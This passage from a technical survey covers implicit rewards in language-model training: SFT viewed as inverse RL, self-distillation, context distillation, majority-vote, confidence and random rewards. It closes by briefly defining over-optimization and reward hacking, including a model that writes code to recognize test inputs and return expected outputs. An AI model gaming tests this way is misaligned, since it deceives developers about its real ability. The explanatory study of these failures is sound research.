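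For language models, the KL-penalized objective supplies an assumption of this kind. Li and colleagues treat the demonstrator as π_r, the optimal policy under that objective for an unknown reward r, and look for the r that makes the demonstrations most probable:

$$\max_{r}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\log \pi_r(y\mid x)\right]$$

If r can be any function, π_r can be any policy over the responses that the reference model can generate. Choosing the best reward is then the same as choosing the policy that gives the demonstrations the highest probability, which is what SFT does. The inferred reward is the log-ratio reward of the trained model, plus a constant for each prompt.

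The two problems have different solutions when the reward is limited. In an example from Li and colleagues, the reference model gives three responses equal probability and the demonstrations contain only the third. Ideal SFT gives the third response a probability of 1. If the reward must lie between 0 and R, the best policy gives it a probability of only e^(R/β)/(2 + e^(R/β)), which is 0.91 for R = 3β, and the other two responses share the rest.

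The inferred reward reflects whatever the demonstrator does. Take the earlier question with answers A, B and C, and suppose that ideal SFT copies one of two demonstrators, one skilled and one careless:

| Answer | Pass rate | Reference model | Skilled demonstrator | Log-ratio reward (β = 1) | Careless demonstrator | Log-ratio reward (β = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.10 | −1.61 | 0.80 | 0.47 |
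| B | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.15 | −0.69 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 1.10 | 0.05 | −1.39 |

Copying the careless demonstrator lowers the overall pass rate from 0.43 to 0.28. The trained model is still exactly optimal for its inferred reward, but that reward is highest for the worst answer. The reward measures how much more often the demonstrator gives an answer than the reference model does, so it tracks quality only if the demonstrator's habits also track quality.

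### The derivation from total variation

Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion less directly in *Implicit Reward as the Bridge*. They argue that SFT is a special case of learning an implicit reward, and that this reward has the same form as DPO's. They work with individual tokens, but the argument is easier to follow for whole responses. Let π_E be the demonstrator's distribution.

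1. The starting objective is to match the demonstrator while staying near the reference model, by minimizing D(π, π_E) + β KL(π‖π_ref). D is an f-divergence, one of a family of measures of the difference between two distributions. Each member of the family comes from its own function f.
2. Every f has a conjugate, f\*(t), which is the largest value of ut − f(u) over all allowed u. With the conjugate, the problem becomes a search for a reward:

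$$-\min_{r}\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_E}\big[f^*(-r)\big]+\max_{\pi}\big(\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\big)\Big\}$$

3. The inner maximum is the familiar KL-penalized objective, whose best value is β log Z(x).
4. Wang and colleagues choose total variation as the divergence, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. They give its conjugate as f\*(t) = t. The problem is then to maximize the average of r over the demonstrations, minus β log Z(x).
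5. Writing r as β log(π/π_ref) + β log Z(x) cancels the Z(x) terms and leaves the average of β log(π/π_ref) over the demonstrations. Since π_ref is fixed, maximizing this is SFT.

The fourth step holds only for some rewards. For total variation, f(u) is ½|u − 1|, where u is a ratio of probabilities and so can't be negative. Its conjugate at t, the negative of the reward, equals t only when t is between −½ and ½. When t is above ½, the conjugate is infinite, which rules out rewards below −½. When t is below −½, the conjugate stays at −½, so a reward above ½ counts only as ½. SFT does not limit its log-ratio reward to this range.

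In the three-answer example with β = 1 and the skilled demonstrator, the objective in the first step is smallest at probabilities of about 0.34, 0.30 and 0.36, while SFT reaches 0.10, 0.30 and 0.60. The two results agree only when β times the spread of the log ratios is at most 1, which here requires a β below about 0.37.

The conclusion about implicit rewards doesn't depend on this step. The maximum-likelihood version of IRL leads to SFT without using total variation, and any pair of models from before and after training defines a log-ratio reward. Without the step, however, SFT is not generally the total-variation case of the matching objective.

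In the SFT objective, log π_ref is a constant, so it has no effect on the gradient and nothing keeps the model near its starting point. Wang and colleagues suggest compensating with a smaller learning rate. When they lowered the rate for SFT and then ran DPO as before, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 15.6% to 21.5% for Mistral-7B and from 17.3% to 19.4% for Llama-3-8B. These gains are only weak evidence for the theory, because smaller steps might help for many reasons.

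### How much the inferred reward says about quality

In *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues tested whether rewards inferred from demonstrations predict the quality of new responses. They rewrote IQLearn, an existing IRL method, so that its loss is the SFT loss plus λ times the square of each token's implicit reward, suitably scaled. With λ = 0, only the SFT loss remains. They then generated responses with the trained models, summed the implicit rewards of the tokens in each response, and compared the total with a standard score for the task. The table gives rank correlations, where 1 means the two measures order the responses identically and 0 means no relation.

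| Task and measure | Plain imitation (λ = 0) | IQLearn |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, word overlap with a human summary | −0.05 | 0.64 |
| Translation, word overlap with a human translation | −0.05 | 0.43 |
| Grade-school math, accuracy with a calculator | −0.02 | 0.17 |

In Wulfmeier and colleagues' comparison, plain imitation produced a reward that was almost useless for ranking responses. However, the IQLearn models also trained on some of their own samples, and the rewards were computed from one network's raw outputs, without dividing by a reference model's probabilities. Wang and colleagues came closer to testing the log-ratio reward. At several points during SFT, they measured the DPO loss on labeled pairs of responses. This loss is low when the log ratios agree with the labels, and models with a lower loss tended to score higher on AlpacaEval 2. SFT can therefore move the log-ratio reward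 towards what evaluators prefer, but the algebra doesn't guarantee that it will.

### Rewriting the SFT gradient

Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, find a reward in the gradient instead of in the finished model. The policy gradient averages over the model's own samples, while SFT uses a fixed demonstration y\*. The SFT direction can still take the form of an average over samples if every response except y\* counts for nothing:

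$$\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y^*\mid x)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\frac{\mathbf{1}(y=y^*)}{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right]$$

SFT has the form of a policy gradient whose reward is 1 for an exact match with the demonstration y\* and 0 otherwise, divided by the model's probability of the response. The model writes y\* with probability π_θ(y\*|x), and dividing the reward by this probability cancels it, which leaves the SFT gradient. If the model gives demonstration C a probability of 0.2, the reward for C is 5. For a long demonstration with a probability of one in a trillion, the reward is a trillion.

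This quantity is an unusual reward because its average is always 1, so SFT can't be increasing that average. For example, once training has raised C's probability to 0.5, the reward for C is 2, and the average is still 0.5 × 2 = 1. A more natural reward leaves out the division and is 1 for an exact match with the demonstration and 0 otherwise. Its expected value is the model's probability of writing the demonstration, and the SFT loss is minus the log of that probability. With one demonstration per prompt, SFT therefore maximizes the log of an expected reward, as ReST-EM does, but the reward is for exact copying rather than a correct answer.

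Wu and colleagues describe their rewriting as only a "theoretical lens". They use it to argue that dividing by the model's probability gives too much weight to demonstrations the model would rarely write, which harms performance on new problems. Their remedy, dynamic fine-tuning, cancels the division by multiplying the loss by that probability. They weight each token separately because the probability of a whole response is too small to work with.

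They trained several models on 100,000 worked math solutions and averaged accuracy over five benchmarks. Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 21.3% to 23.6% with SFT and to 37.2% with the weighting. LLaMA-3.1-8B rose from 1.0% to 6.3% and 11.0%, respectively. The benefit depends on the data, since the same kind of weighting lowered accuracy on medical questions in Zhu and colleagues' experiments. The weighting makes a demonstration count for less when the model assigns it a low probability. This helps if the model's existing tendencies suit the task, but hurts if the demonstrations contain something it needs to learn.

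### The model's own samples as losers

Another group of methods turns demonstrations into comparisons. Li and colleagues show that the gradient of their IRL objective is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim D,\;\tilde y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(\tilde y\mid x)\right]$$

where y is a demonstration and ỹ is the model's own response to the same prompt. An update in this direction raises the probability of the demonstration and lowers that of the sample. If the samples are fresh, though, the second term averages to zero, because the probabilities of all responses must add up to one. What remains is the ordinary SFT gradient.

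In practice, Li and colleagues generate samples only a few times during training, so the samples go out of date and the second term starts to matter. They also put the difference between the two log ratios through the same logistic function as DPO, which gives DPO with the demonstration as the winner and the model's own sample as the loser. If the developer generates samples only once, their method becomes the earlier method self-play fine-tuning (SPIN).

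These methods add a preference label to every pair, but they assign it by a fixed rule, without anyone reading the responses. They always mark the demonstration as better than the model's sample, even when it is worse. This rule is sensible only if demonstrations are usually better than samples, and it becomes uninformative once the model writes as well as the demonstrator.

On six standard benchmarks, the method raised a 7-billion-parameter SFT model's average score from 59.5% to 61.0%, about the same as two rounds of SPIN. A smaller experiment used pairs of chatbot responses in which people had marked the better one. Li and colleagues trained models on the preferred responses alone, then checked which response in each test pair the models assigned a higher probability. On average, the plain SFT model assigned a higher probability to the rejected responses, while the models trained with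 both of their IRL methods assigned a higher probability to the preferred ones.

### Self-distillation fine-tuning

Shenfeld and colleagues wanted to learn from demonstrations while training on the model's own samples, which tends to cause less forgetting of earlier skills. Their method, self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), relies on the fact that a language model can often follow an example in its prompt without any training. It uses the model in two roles. The student sees only the question x. The teacher sees the question and a demonstration c, followed by an instruction to write a response of its own. One step of training goes as follows:

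1. The student writes a response to the question.
2. The teacher reads the student's response and computes how probable each possible next token would have been at every position, given the demonstration.
3. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

To find the reward, Shenfeld and colleagues start from the KL-penalized objective, with the current student π_k as the reference model. The reward is then the log ratio between the optimal next policy and π_k. Nobody knows the optimal policy, so they assume that the model with the demonstration in its prompt is close to it. Apart from scale and a constant, this gives

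$$r(x,y,c)=\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x,c)}{\pi_k(y\mid x)}$$

A response earns a high reward if seeing the demonstration makes the model more likely to write it. Suppose the student gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the teacher gives them 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. The rewards are −0.92, −0.41 and 1.10. A policy gradient step raises C's probability, lowers A's and barely changes B's. If the rewards stayed at these values, training without a KL penalty would eventually put nearly all the probability on C. But the rewards depend on the current student, so they shrink as the student approaches the teacher and are all zero when the two agree.

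The average reward of the student's responses is minus the KL divergence of the student from the teacher, so a policy gradient step with this reward also reduces the divergence. The match with RL is less exact in practice. Shenfeld and colleagues report that the KL divergence in the opposite direction, from teacher to student, worked best. Their teacher also uses a running average of the student's past parameters, because training became unstable when the teacher was an exact copy of the current student.

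The researchers tested the central assumption by having Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct choose the correct call to a software tool. The model succeeded on 42% of the examples without a demonstration and on 100% as the teacher, which sees one. The demonstrations contained the correct call, so copying could explain the perfect score, but the reasoning was valid in all 50 teacher responses that the researchers inspected. The teacher also stayed closer to the original model than a model trained by SFT, with a KL divergence of 0.68 nats instead of 1.26. These results support the assumption on one task, but the optimal policy would have to be the closest to the original model of all successful policies, and the test compared the teacher with only one alternative.

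SDFT did better than SFT in most of the experiments. In one, the model had to learn facts about natural disasters that happened after its training data ended. Its indirect questions were about consequences that the training questions did not mention, such as which countries needed aid.

| Test | Before training | SFT | SDFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| New facts, all details correct | 0% | 80% | 89% |
| New facts, indirect questions | 0% | 80% | 98% |
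| Medical questions, Olmo-3-7B-Think | 31.2% | 23.5% | 43.7% |

SFT on the medical demonstrations, which contained no long reasoning, shortened the Olmo model's responses from about 4,600 tokens to 3,300, while SDFT kept them at about 4,200. When Shenfeld and colleagues trained one model on three skills in turn, SDFT largely preserved the earlier skills and SFT did not. Training the student on responses the same teacher had written in advance worked less well than SDFT, so the gains also depend on using the student's own samples.

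SDFT needs a model that learns well from examples in its prompt. On science questions, it beat SFT by seven points with a 14-billion-parameter model and by four points with a 7-billion-parameter model, but did worse than SFT with a 3-billion-parameter model. Training with SDFT also takes about four times as long as with SFT.

A teacher with a text in its prompt sometimes begins "Based on the text...", and students learned to write such phrases even when they had no text. The reward measures how much more probable the demonstration makes a phrase, so it rewards these phrases even though they make the answer worse. Shenfeld and colleagues suppressed them by leaving the first few tokens out of the loss.

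### The objection that likelihood is not value

*Privileged Likelihood is not Automatically Value* (Nguyen, Liu and colleagues, August 2026) challenges the use of such log ratios to decide which tokens deserve credit. In RL, the value of a token is the expected final outcome if the model writes it and then continues as usual. The log ratio instead measures how extra information in the prompt changes the token's probability. A correct solution can get a negative score because the model with the extra information would have phrased it differently.

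The log ratio does track value in one special case, where the informed model writes responses exactly as the uninformed model does when it succeeds. The log ratio of a response would then be the log of its pass rate plus a constant, as in one ideal round of filtering. Putting helpful text in a prompt doesn't guarantee this, so Nguyen and colleagues tested whether it holds.

One experiment used gpt-oss-20b on competition math problems. For each attempted solution, another model wrote a helpful explanation and a plausible but wrong one. The solution's score was the log ratio of its probability given the helpful explanation to its probability given the wrong one. When one correct and one incorrect solution were compared, the correct one scored higher 50.5% of the time, which is no better than chance. The other model could pick the better solution about 94% of the time from the same information,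 so the log ratio failed to capture information that was available. Training with correct final answers as the reward reached 64.2% accuracy. Adding the log ratio to that reward in five different ways gave accuracies between 24.2% and 33.9%.

The results were very different on biology questions, where Qwen3-8B saw only the correct answer as extra information and learned from the log ratio alone. There the score ranked a correct response above an incorrect one 81% to 92% of the time, depending on whether the model reasoned at length first. Accuracy on 50 new questions rose by about 27 points.

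Neither experiment tests SDFT, because neither used demonstrations as the extra information. The biology questions come from the same benchmark as the science questions on which SDFT worked well, and the failure occurred on long mathematical reasoning, which Shenfeld and colleagues deliberately left out. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026), a review of related methods for mathematics, describes another common failure, in which the model's reasoning gradually becomes less varied. Shenfeld and colleagues checked for this on their own tasks and found that SDFT kept its advantage even when the model had up to 128 attempts per question.

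The objection does not change the algebra. SDFT's log ratio is still a reward function, and training still moves the model towards responses that score higher on it. Whether those responses are better depends on the demonstration and how the model uses it.

### Three sources of demonstrations

SFT uses the same loss whatever the origin of its demonstrations, so whether anyone judged them depends on how the developer collected them. Suppose she collects responses from a source with distribution π_src and keeps each response y with probability p(y). With β = 1, ideal SFT on the result gives the log-ratio reward

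$$\log\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}=\log p(y)+\log\frac{\pi_{\text{src}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\text{constant}$$

The first term comes from selection and the second from the difference between the source and the reference model. In rejection sampling, the source is the reference model, so the second term is zero.

**Demonstrations chosen for quality** have each been judged good enough to keep, so the selection reward described earlier applies to them. Qin and Springenberg's lower bound for curated data covers this case. This selection is easy to overlook. For their science questions, Shenfeld and colleagues had GPT-4o write up to eight responses per question and kept one whose final answer was correct. In one of their experiments on learning from demonstrations alone, Li and colleagues used the 10,000 responses that a reward model had scored highest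 in a larger set.

**Demonstrations by people trying to do well** may enter the training set without review. Then p(y) is the same for every response, and the selection term is constant. But π_src itself favors good answers, because the writers aim for them. This case best fits IRL's assumption that the demonstrator is pursuing something. A writer who drafts two answers and submits the better one has also made a verdict that affects the training data, although nobody recorded it. A writer who submits a first attempt may never have judged a finished response at all. Both writers could produce the same data, so nobody can tell from the data whether there was a verdict.

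Some demonstrations are collected without regard to quality, such as every reply in a forum's archive. Whoever chose the forum may have judged its users knowledgeable, but they didn't judge the individual replies, so SFT on the archive involves no verdict in the sense used here. It still produces a log-ratio reward, which favors whatever the forum's users write more often than the reference model does, including their mistakes.

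## Training that does not judge outputs against an outside standard

Fine-tuning on a forum's archive requires text written by other people, but nobody has to judge it. A model can also train on its own responses, but if nobody judges those either, training adds no new information about which responses are better. Yet several methods described as working without outside judgment have raised test scores. Most of them still rely on a less obvious source of judgment, such as an instruction, a vote among the model's own answers, or the model's earlier training.

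### A model's own unfiltered samples

Suppose a developer samples responses from a model and runs SFT on all of them. At the first step, the expected direction of change is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right]=\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\frac{\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}=\nabla_\theta\sum_y\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\nabla_\theta 1=0$$

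When a model is fine-tuned on its own unfiltered samples, the expected gradient at the first step is zero, because the probabilities of all possible responses add up to one whatever the parameters are. This is rejection sampling with a filter that accepts everything, so every response gets the same reward and none is favored. With unlimited samples, later steps don't change the model either, because it already matches its training data.

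Real batches are finite, and their random errors accumulate. Suppose the developer draws 100 answers in the three-answer example, trains the model to match their proportions exactly, and repeats with the new model. The first batch might contain 54 As, 27 Bs and 19 Cs instead of 50, 30 and 20, and the next round starts from those proportions. An answer missing from one batch never comes back. The chance that two sampled answers differ, a simple measure of variety, starts at 0.62. Each round with N samples multiplies the expected value of this chance by 1 − 1/N, so with 100 samples the expected value halves about every 69 rounds.

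Each run eventually puts all the probability on one answer, which is A in 50% of runs, B in 30% and C in 20%. The pass rate averaged over many runs stays at 0.43, although each run ends at 0.2 (A), 0.5 (B) or 0.9 (C). The final model's log-ratio reward strongly favors the surviving answer, but this preference arose by chance.

Real data can prevent this drift. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) prove in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* that repeated training on a mixture of real data and the model's own unjudged samples converges to the best available fit to the real data. The result holds if this fit is close enough and training starts near it.

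The zero gradient also depends on sampling at the model's own probabilities. Developers often use a lower temperature, which makes likely tokens even more likely. In the example, a temperature of 0.5 squares the model's probabilities and rescales them to 0.66 for A, 0.24 for B and 0.11 for C. After one ideal round of training on these samples, the log-ratio reward with β = 1 is the log of each answer's original probability, plus a constant. Training therefore gives higher rewards to answers that were already more likely, and the pass rate falls from 0.43 to 0.34.

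### When users choose among the samples

People often select a model's outputs before the outputs reach a training set. The image generator Midjourney shows four images for each request, and the user can enlarge a favorite. The JourneyDB data set contains only images that users enlarged. A developer who trains on it has no reward function and never sees the rejected images.

Ferbach and colleagues model the user's choice with an extension of the Bradley-Terry model. The user sees K samples and picks one, with probability proportional to the exponential of its reward. The next model learns to imitate the picks. When K is very large, one round gives the optimum of the KL-penalized objective with β = 1, and t rounds give the optimum with β = 1/t, as with repeated filtering. For any K, each round raises the average of e^r by at least (K − 1)/K times the variance of e^r, divided by the highest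 possible value of e^r. When K is 1, the samples are unfiltered and this guaranteed gain is zero.

The table shows one ideal round when A, B and C have strengths (values of e^r) of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9:

| Samples the user chooses from | A | B | C | Average strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.55 |
| unlimited | 0.23 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.60 |

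If the rounds continue, the model eventually produces only the samples that users like best. It loses variety, as it does under drift, but here the users' choices determine what survives. If some users are malicious, their choices shape the model too. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) simulated such users on a set of small images and found that adding a limited amount of real data did not protect the model. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) considers users whose tastes change in response to the model, so the reward can drift too.

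### Instructions in place of verdicts

Context distillation trains a model to behave without an instruction the way it already behaves with one. Askell, Bai and colleagues introduced it in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), using a long prompt of example conversations with a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. If c is the instruction or other text in the prompt, an ideal run gives π_new(y|x) = π_ref(y|x, c). The log-ratio reward has the same form as in self-distillation from demonstrations, with the instruction replacing the demonstration. The developer states the standard once, in the prompt, so nobody needs to score or discard responses.

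Judgments of outputs may still have shaped the result. A developer who tries several wordings of a prompt and keeps the one that produces the best responses has judged those responses, even if none of them enters the training data. The model may also have learned to follow instructions through earlier training on human preferences. It could already produce the trained behavior when prompted.

The first stage of Constitutional AI, which Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic described in 2022, also relied on written standards. A model trained with RLHF to be helpful answered prompts meant to provoke harmful responses. The developers then asked it to criticize its response according to a written principle and revise it. They repeated this several times and ran SFT on the revisions from every round. Each critique counts as a verdict, though it leads to a revision instead of a score. In the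 second stage, a model compared pairs of responses, and a reward model fitted to its choices supplied the reward for RL.

Some recent methods that use extra text in the prompt also filter or score responses. One example is *G-Zero*, which Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) call "verifier-free". One model writes a question and a hint, and a second model answers the question with and without the hint. DPO then trains the second model, always with the hinted answer as the preferred one. No one checks either answer, but the program measures how much the hint lowers the probability of the unhinted answer and discards the half of the pairs with the largest drops. The size of the drop is also the main part of an RL reward for the model that writes the hints.

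A misleading hint can also produce a large shift, so the score does not show that the hinted answer is better. The paper's performance guarantee weakens the more often the winner is the worse answer. Huang and colleagues report improvements including 3.74 points on AlpacaEval and 5.21 points on a 2025 mathematics competition.

In *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, Wu and Raghunathan (2026) train a model to find errors in math solutions by imitating its own behavior when the correct solution is in its prompt. They add an RL reward for accepting correct attempts and rejecting incorrect ones. Qwen3-8B solved 27.4% of a set of hard problems when this verifier guided its revisions, compared with 20.6% when it used its own untrained verification.

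In a version that the paper labels as not using reference solutions, the model criticized its own attempts without help. RL training on the resulting revisions raised its first-attempt accuracy from 23.7% to 29.8%, but the RL reward still depends on whether the final answer matches the known one. Similarly, in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) train models only to judge their own solutions, using labels that come from known answers.

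### Majority votes as labels

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, replaced the known answer with a vote. The model writes 64 responses to a question, and the most common final answer becomes the label. Responses with that answer get a reward of 1 and the others get 0. GRPO then trains the model on 32 of the responses. The reward is explicit, but the standard it applies comes entirely from the model. Zuo and colleagues trained on the test questions themselves, without using the answers:

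| Model | AIME 2024, before and after | MATH-500, before and after | GPQA, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9%, 40.2% | 46.7%, 83.4% | 29.1%, 27.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9%, 24.0% | 55.8%, 83.2% | 33.2%, 37.7% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 4.6%, 10.0% | 48.6%, 63.7% | 30.8%, 34.1% |

Voting helps when the most common answer is usually right. In the three-answer example, the most common answer is A, which is the least likely to pass. KL-penalized RL with the vote as reward and β = 1 would raise A's probability from 0.50 to 0.73 and lower the overall pass rate from 0.43 to 0.32.

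At the start of training on AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's majority vote was right on only 37% of the questions, but 92% of the rewards were correct. Zuo and colleagues call this a "lucky hit". When the vote produced a wrong label, the model's other wrong answers were so varied that most of them did not match it and correctly received a reward of 0. They see this as one reason training works on hard questions.

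The 92% figure is less impressive than it looks because the model started with an accuracy of 12.9%. Giving every response a reward of 0 would have been right about 87% of the time and taught the model nothing. When the vote on a question is wrong, every response that gets a reward of 1 is also wrong.

Training nevertheless did more than copy the original votes. On a set of competition problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter model's single-attempt accuracy after training was more than 20 points above its majority-vote accuracy before training. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) offers a possible explanation. It proves that if the majority answer to a question stays the same, training converges to a policy that always gives that answer. But training on one question can also change the answers to others.

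He and colleagues trained a small Qwen model separately on each of 25 math problems, rewarding confident responses instead of using a vote. On 22 of them, the model only became surer of its original answer, right or wrong. Two answers changed from wrong to right and one from right to wrong. They also trained the model on each of six problems for which its highest-reward answers were mostly wrong, and it still learned to solve two other problems. Training on a problem where greater confidence does harm can therefore still make the model more confident on other problems, where its favored answer is right.

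### Confidence as a reward

Voting requires answers that a program can compare. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, instead reward the model for being confident while it writes. Their measure, self-certainty, is

$$r(x,y)=\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\mathrm{KL}\big(U\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)$$

where |y| is the number of tokens in the response, y_{<t} is the text before token t, and U gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability. The reward is high when the model concentrates its probability on a few possible next tokens. The method, Intuitor, uses this number in GRPO where a verifier's result would normally go. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 7,500 math problems with three different rewards:

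| Reward | GSM8K | MATH-500 | Writing code (LiveCodeBench) | Predicting program output (CRUXEval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 67.3% | 54.4% | 9.3% | 23.6% |
| Known answers | 82.6% | 63.6% | 8.5% | 34.1% |
| Most common answer | 82.0% | 63.6% | 8.6% | 29.9% |
| Self-certainty | 79.2% | 61.2% | 15.3% | 41.6% |

The paper's title is accurate in that the reward is not external, but training still gives every response a numerical score.

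Much of the gain can come from abilities the model already had. Before training, a 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 0.2% of GSM8K problems, because it responded to chat-style prompts with repetitive nonsense. Training with Intuitor raised this to 71.1%. The model had probably already learned grade-school arithmetic in pretraining, and training on its own confidence probably taught it to answer in the expected format.

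### How long the gains last

He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 math problems, using majority votes among its own answers. At first it improved as fast as a model trained with the correct answers. Later, its agreement with the majority votes kept rising while its accuracy fell. Changing the training settings could delay this decline, but even with the most stable settings the model collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

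They also tested four measures of confidence. Self-certainty worked for about as long as voting, and the others failed sooner. Rewarding the total probability of a response led to very short answers, since every extra token lowers that probability. Rewarding low average entropy per token led to repetitive text, because repeated words are easy to predict. *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026) tries to make the gains last by comparing the certainty of different responses to the same prompt and using the comparisons selectively.

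*When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) attributes the decline in vote-based training to wrong labels. The share of correct labels fell before accuracy dropped sharply, as the model reinforced its own mistakes. Leaving out the questions with wrong labels kept training stable, but identifying those questions requires the true answers. Vote counts give some indication of which labels are wrong. *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Signal Amplification in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that very frequent answers are mostly right, rare ones are mostly wrong, and those in between are a major source of false rewards. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) corrects popular wrong answers with an external tool, so the training again relies on an outside judgment.

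Training on few problems also avoids the collapse. In 600-step runs, models trained on 32 or 128 problems stayed stable, while those trained on 512 or more did not. He and colleagues suggest that a small set changes the model's behavior only locally. They found that a model trained on 32 problems moved about half as far from the reference model as one trained on 512. This may be why training on a small test set, as Zuo and colleagues did, works better than results on large data sets suggest.

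He et al. conclude that rewards based on a model's votes or confidence amplify its existing preferences and cannot keep adding new abilities. They found more lasting improvement when the model explicitly checked its own work on an arithmetic puzzle, where checking a solution is much easier than finding one. The reward in that experiment did not use correct answers either, but the model could check its solutions against the rules of arithmetic rather than its own confidence.

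### Rewards with no information

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on math problems and assigned rewards at random. The model's accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when correct answers were rewarded. The paper also reports gains of at least 15 points from other uninformative rewards, including some given for incorrect answers.

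This is surprising given the zero-gradient result. If a coin toss sets the reward regardless of the response, the expected policy gradient is the average reward times the expected gradient of log π, which is itself zero. Random rewards should therefore cause only drift, as training on unfiltered samples does.

Shao and colleagues' explanation is that GRPO does not follow the policy gradient exactly. It takes several steps on each batch and clips the updates to keep those steps small. With a typical limit of 20%, once a token's probability has risen or fallen by more than 20% since sampling, only updates that move it back count. A token that starts at 0.9 cannot rise by 20%, so clipping can only block updates that lower its probability, while a rare token can hit either limit. Random updates therefore tend to make common tokens more common. In Qwen2.5-Math, this made the model reason in program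 code even more often, which happened to help with math.

Others dispute this account. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the debate, describes two alternative explanations. The first is that the model saw the test questions in pretraining, which is called contamination. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On an uncontaminated benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable improvement. The second explanation is that the gains come from the strength of the starting model. Its proponents argue that the clipping effect is too small to matter and report gains for models outside the Qwen family. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) found that clipped updates under random rewards mainly changed entropy, and argues that its training data was not contaminated.

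The review regards the question as open, partly because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings. The gains largely disappeared on the newer AIME 2025 problems, and Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse in Shao and colleagues' experiments. Random rewards also lowered accuracy in Chaudhry's list-question task. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the scores in Shao and colleagues' paper and similar ones with official or standardized results and found discrepancies. They argue that if RL has improved a model's reasoning, the trained model should at least beat the original model prompted with a few worked examples.

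*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) used random rewards to study what a model already knows. The experimenters replaced the math questions with random tokens and trained an OLMo-2 model with and without an instruction to solve a math problem. The two runs ended with very different accuracy. In a separate test, they trained two versions of the model on identical responses and random rewards, and one changed more than the other. The prompt and the starting model therefore affect the outcome even when the reward is unrelated to correctness.

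### Training on wrong answers

Wrong answers can be useful training data. He et al. selected 32 problems on which the model's majority answer was nearly always wrong and trained the model on those majority answers anyway. The model became more consistent in its wrong answers to those problems, but its accuracy on two separate math tests improved.

In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (2025), Li, Cao and colleagues used SFT to train a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on long reasoning traces from stronger models. Training only on traces that ended in wrong answers reduced accuracy by 3.2% compared with training on correct ones. Shuffling or deleting steps reduced accuracy much more.

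This experiment still filters the traces, but it selects those that end in wrong answers. The filter therefore makes the log-ratio reward higher for wrong answers, while the choice of source models makes it higher for long, orderly reasoning, which those models write much more often than the reference model does. The choice of source evidently mattered more than the filter. Developers commonly train reasoning models with rewards for correct answers, so those rewards may have shaped even the traces that end in wrong answers.

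## Whether implicit rewards fail in the ways stated rewards do

Any two models define a log-ratio reward, so finding such a reward in a training method reveals little about how the trained model will behave. If filters and preference labels act as rewards, models trained on them should also show the known faults of reward optimization. One is over-optimization, in which the score keeps rising during training while the quality it is meant to measure gets worse. Another is reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score in a way the developer did not intend, for instance by writing a program that recognizes the test inputs and returns the expected outputs.

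Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured over-optimization with explicit rewards. They used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human raters and trained a second reward model, the proxy, on its labels. They then optimized against the proxy and tracked the gold score, using both RL and best-of-n sampling, which keeps whichever of n responses the proxy scores highest. Too much optimization lowered the gold score with either method, though the curves had different shapes.

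### Over-optimization by selection alone

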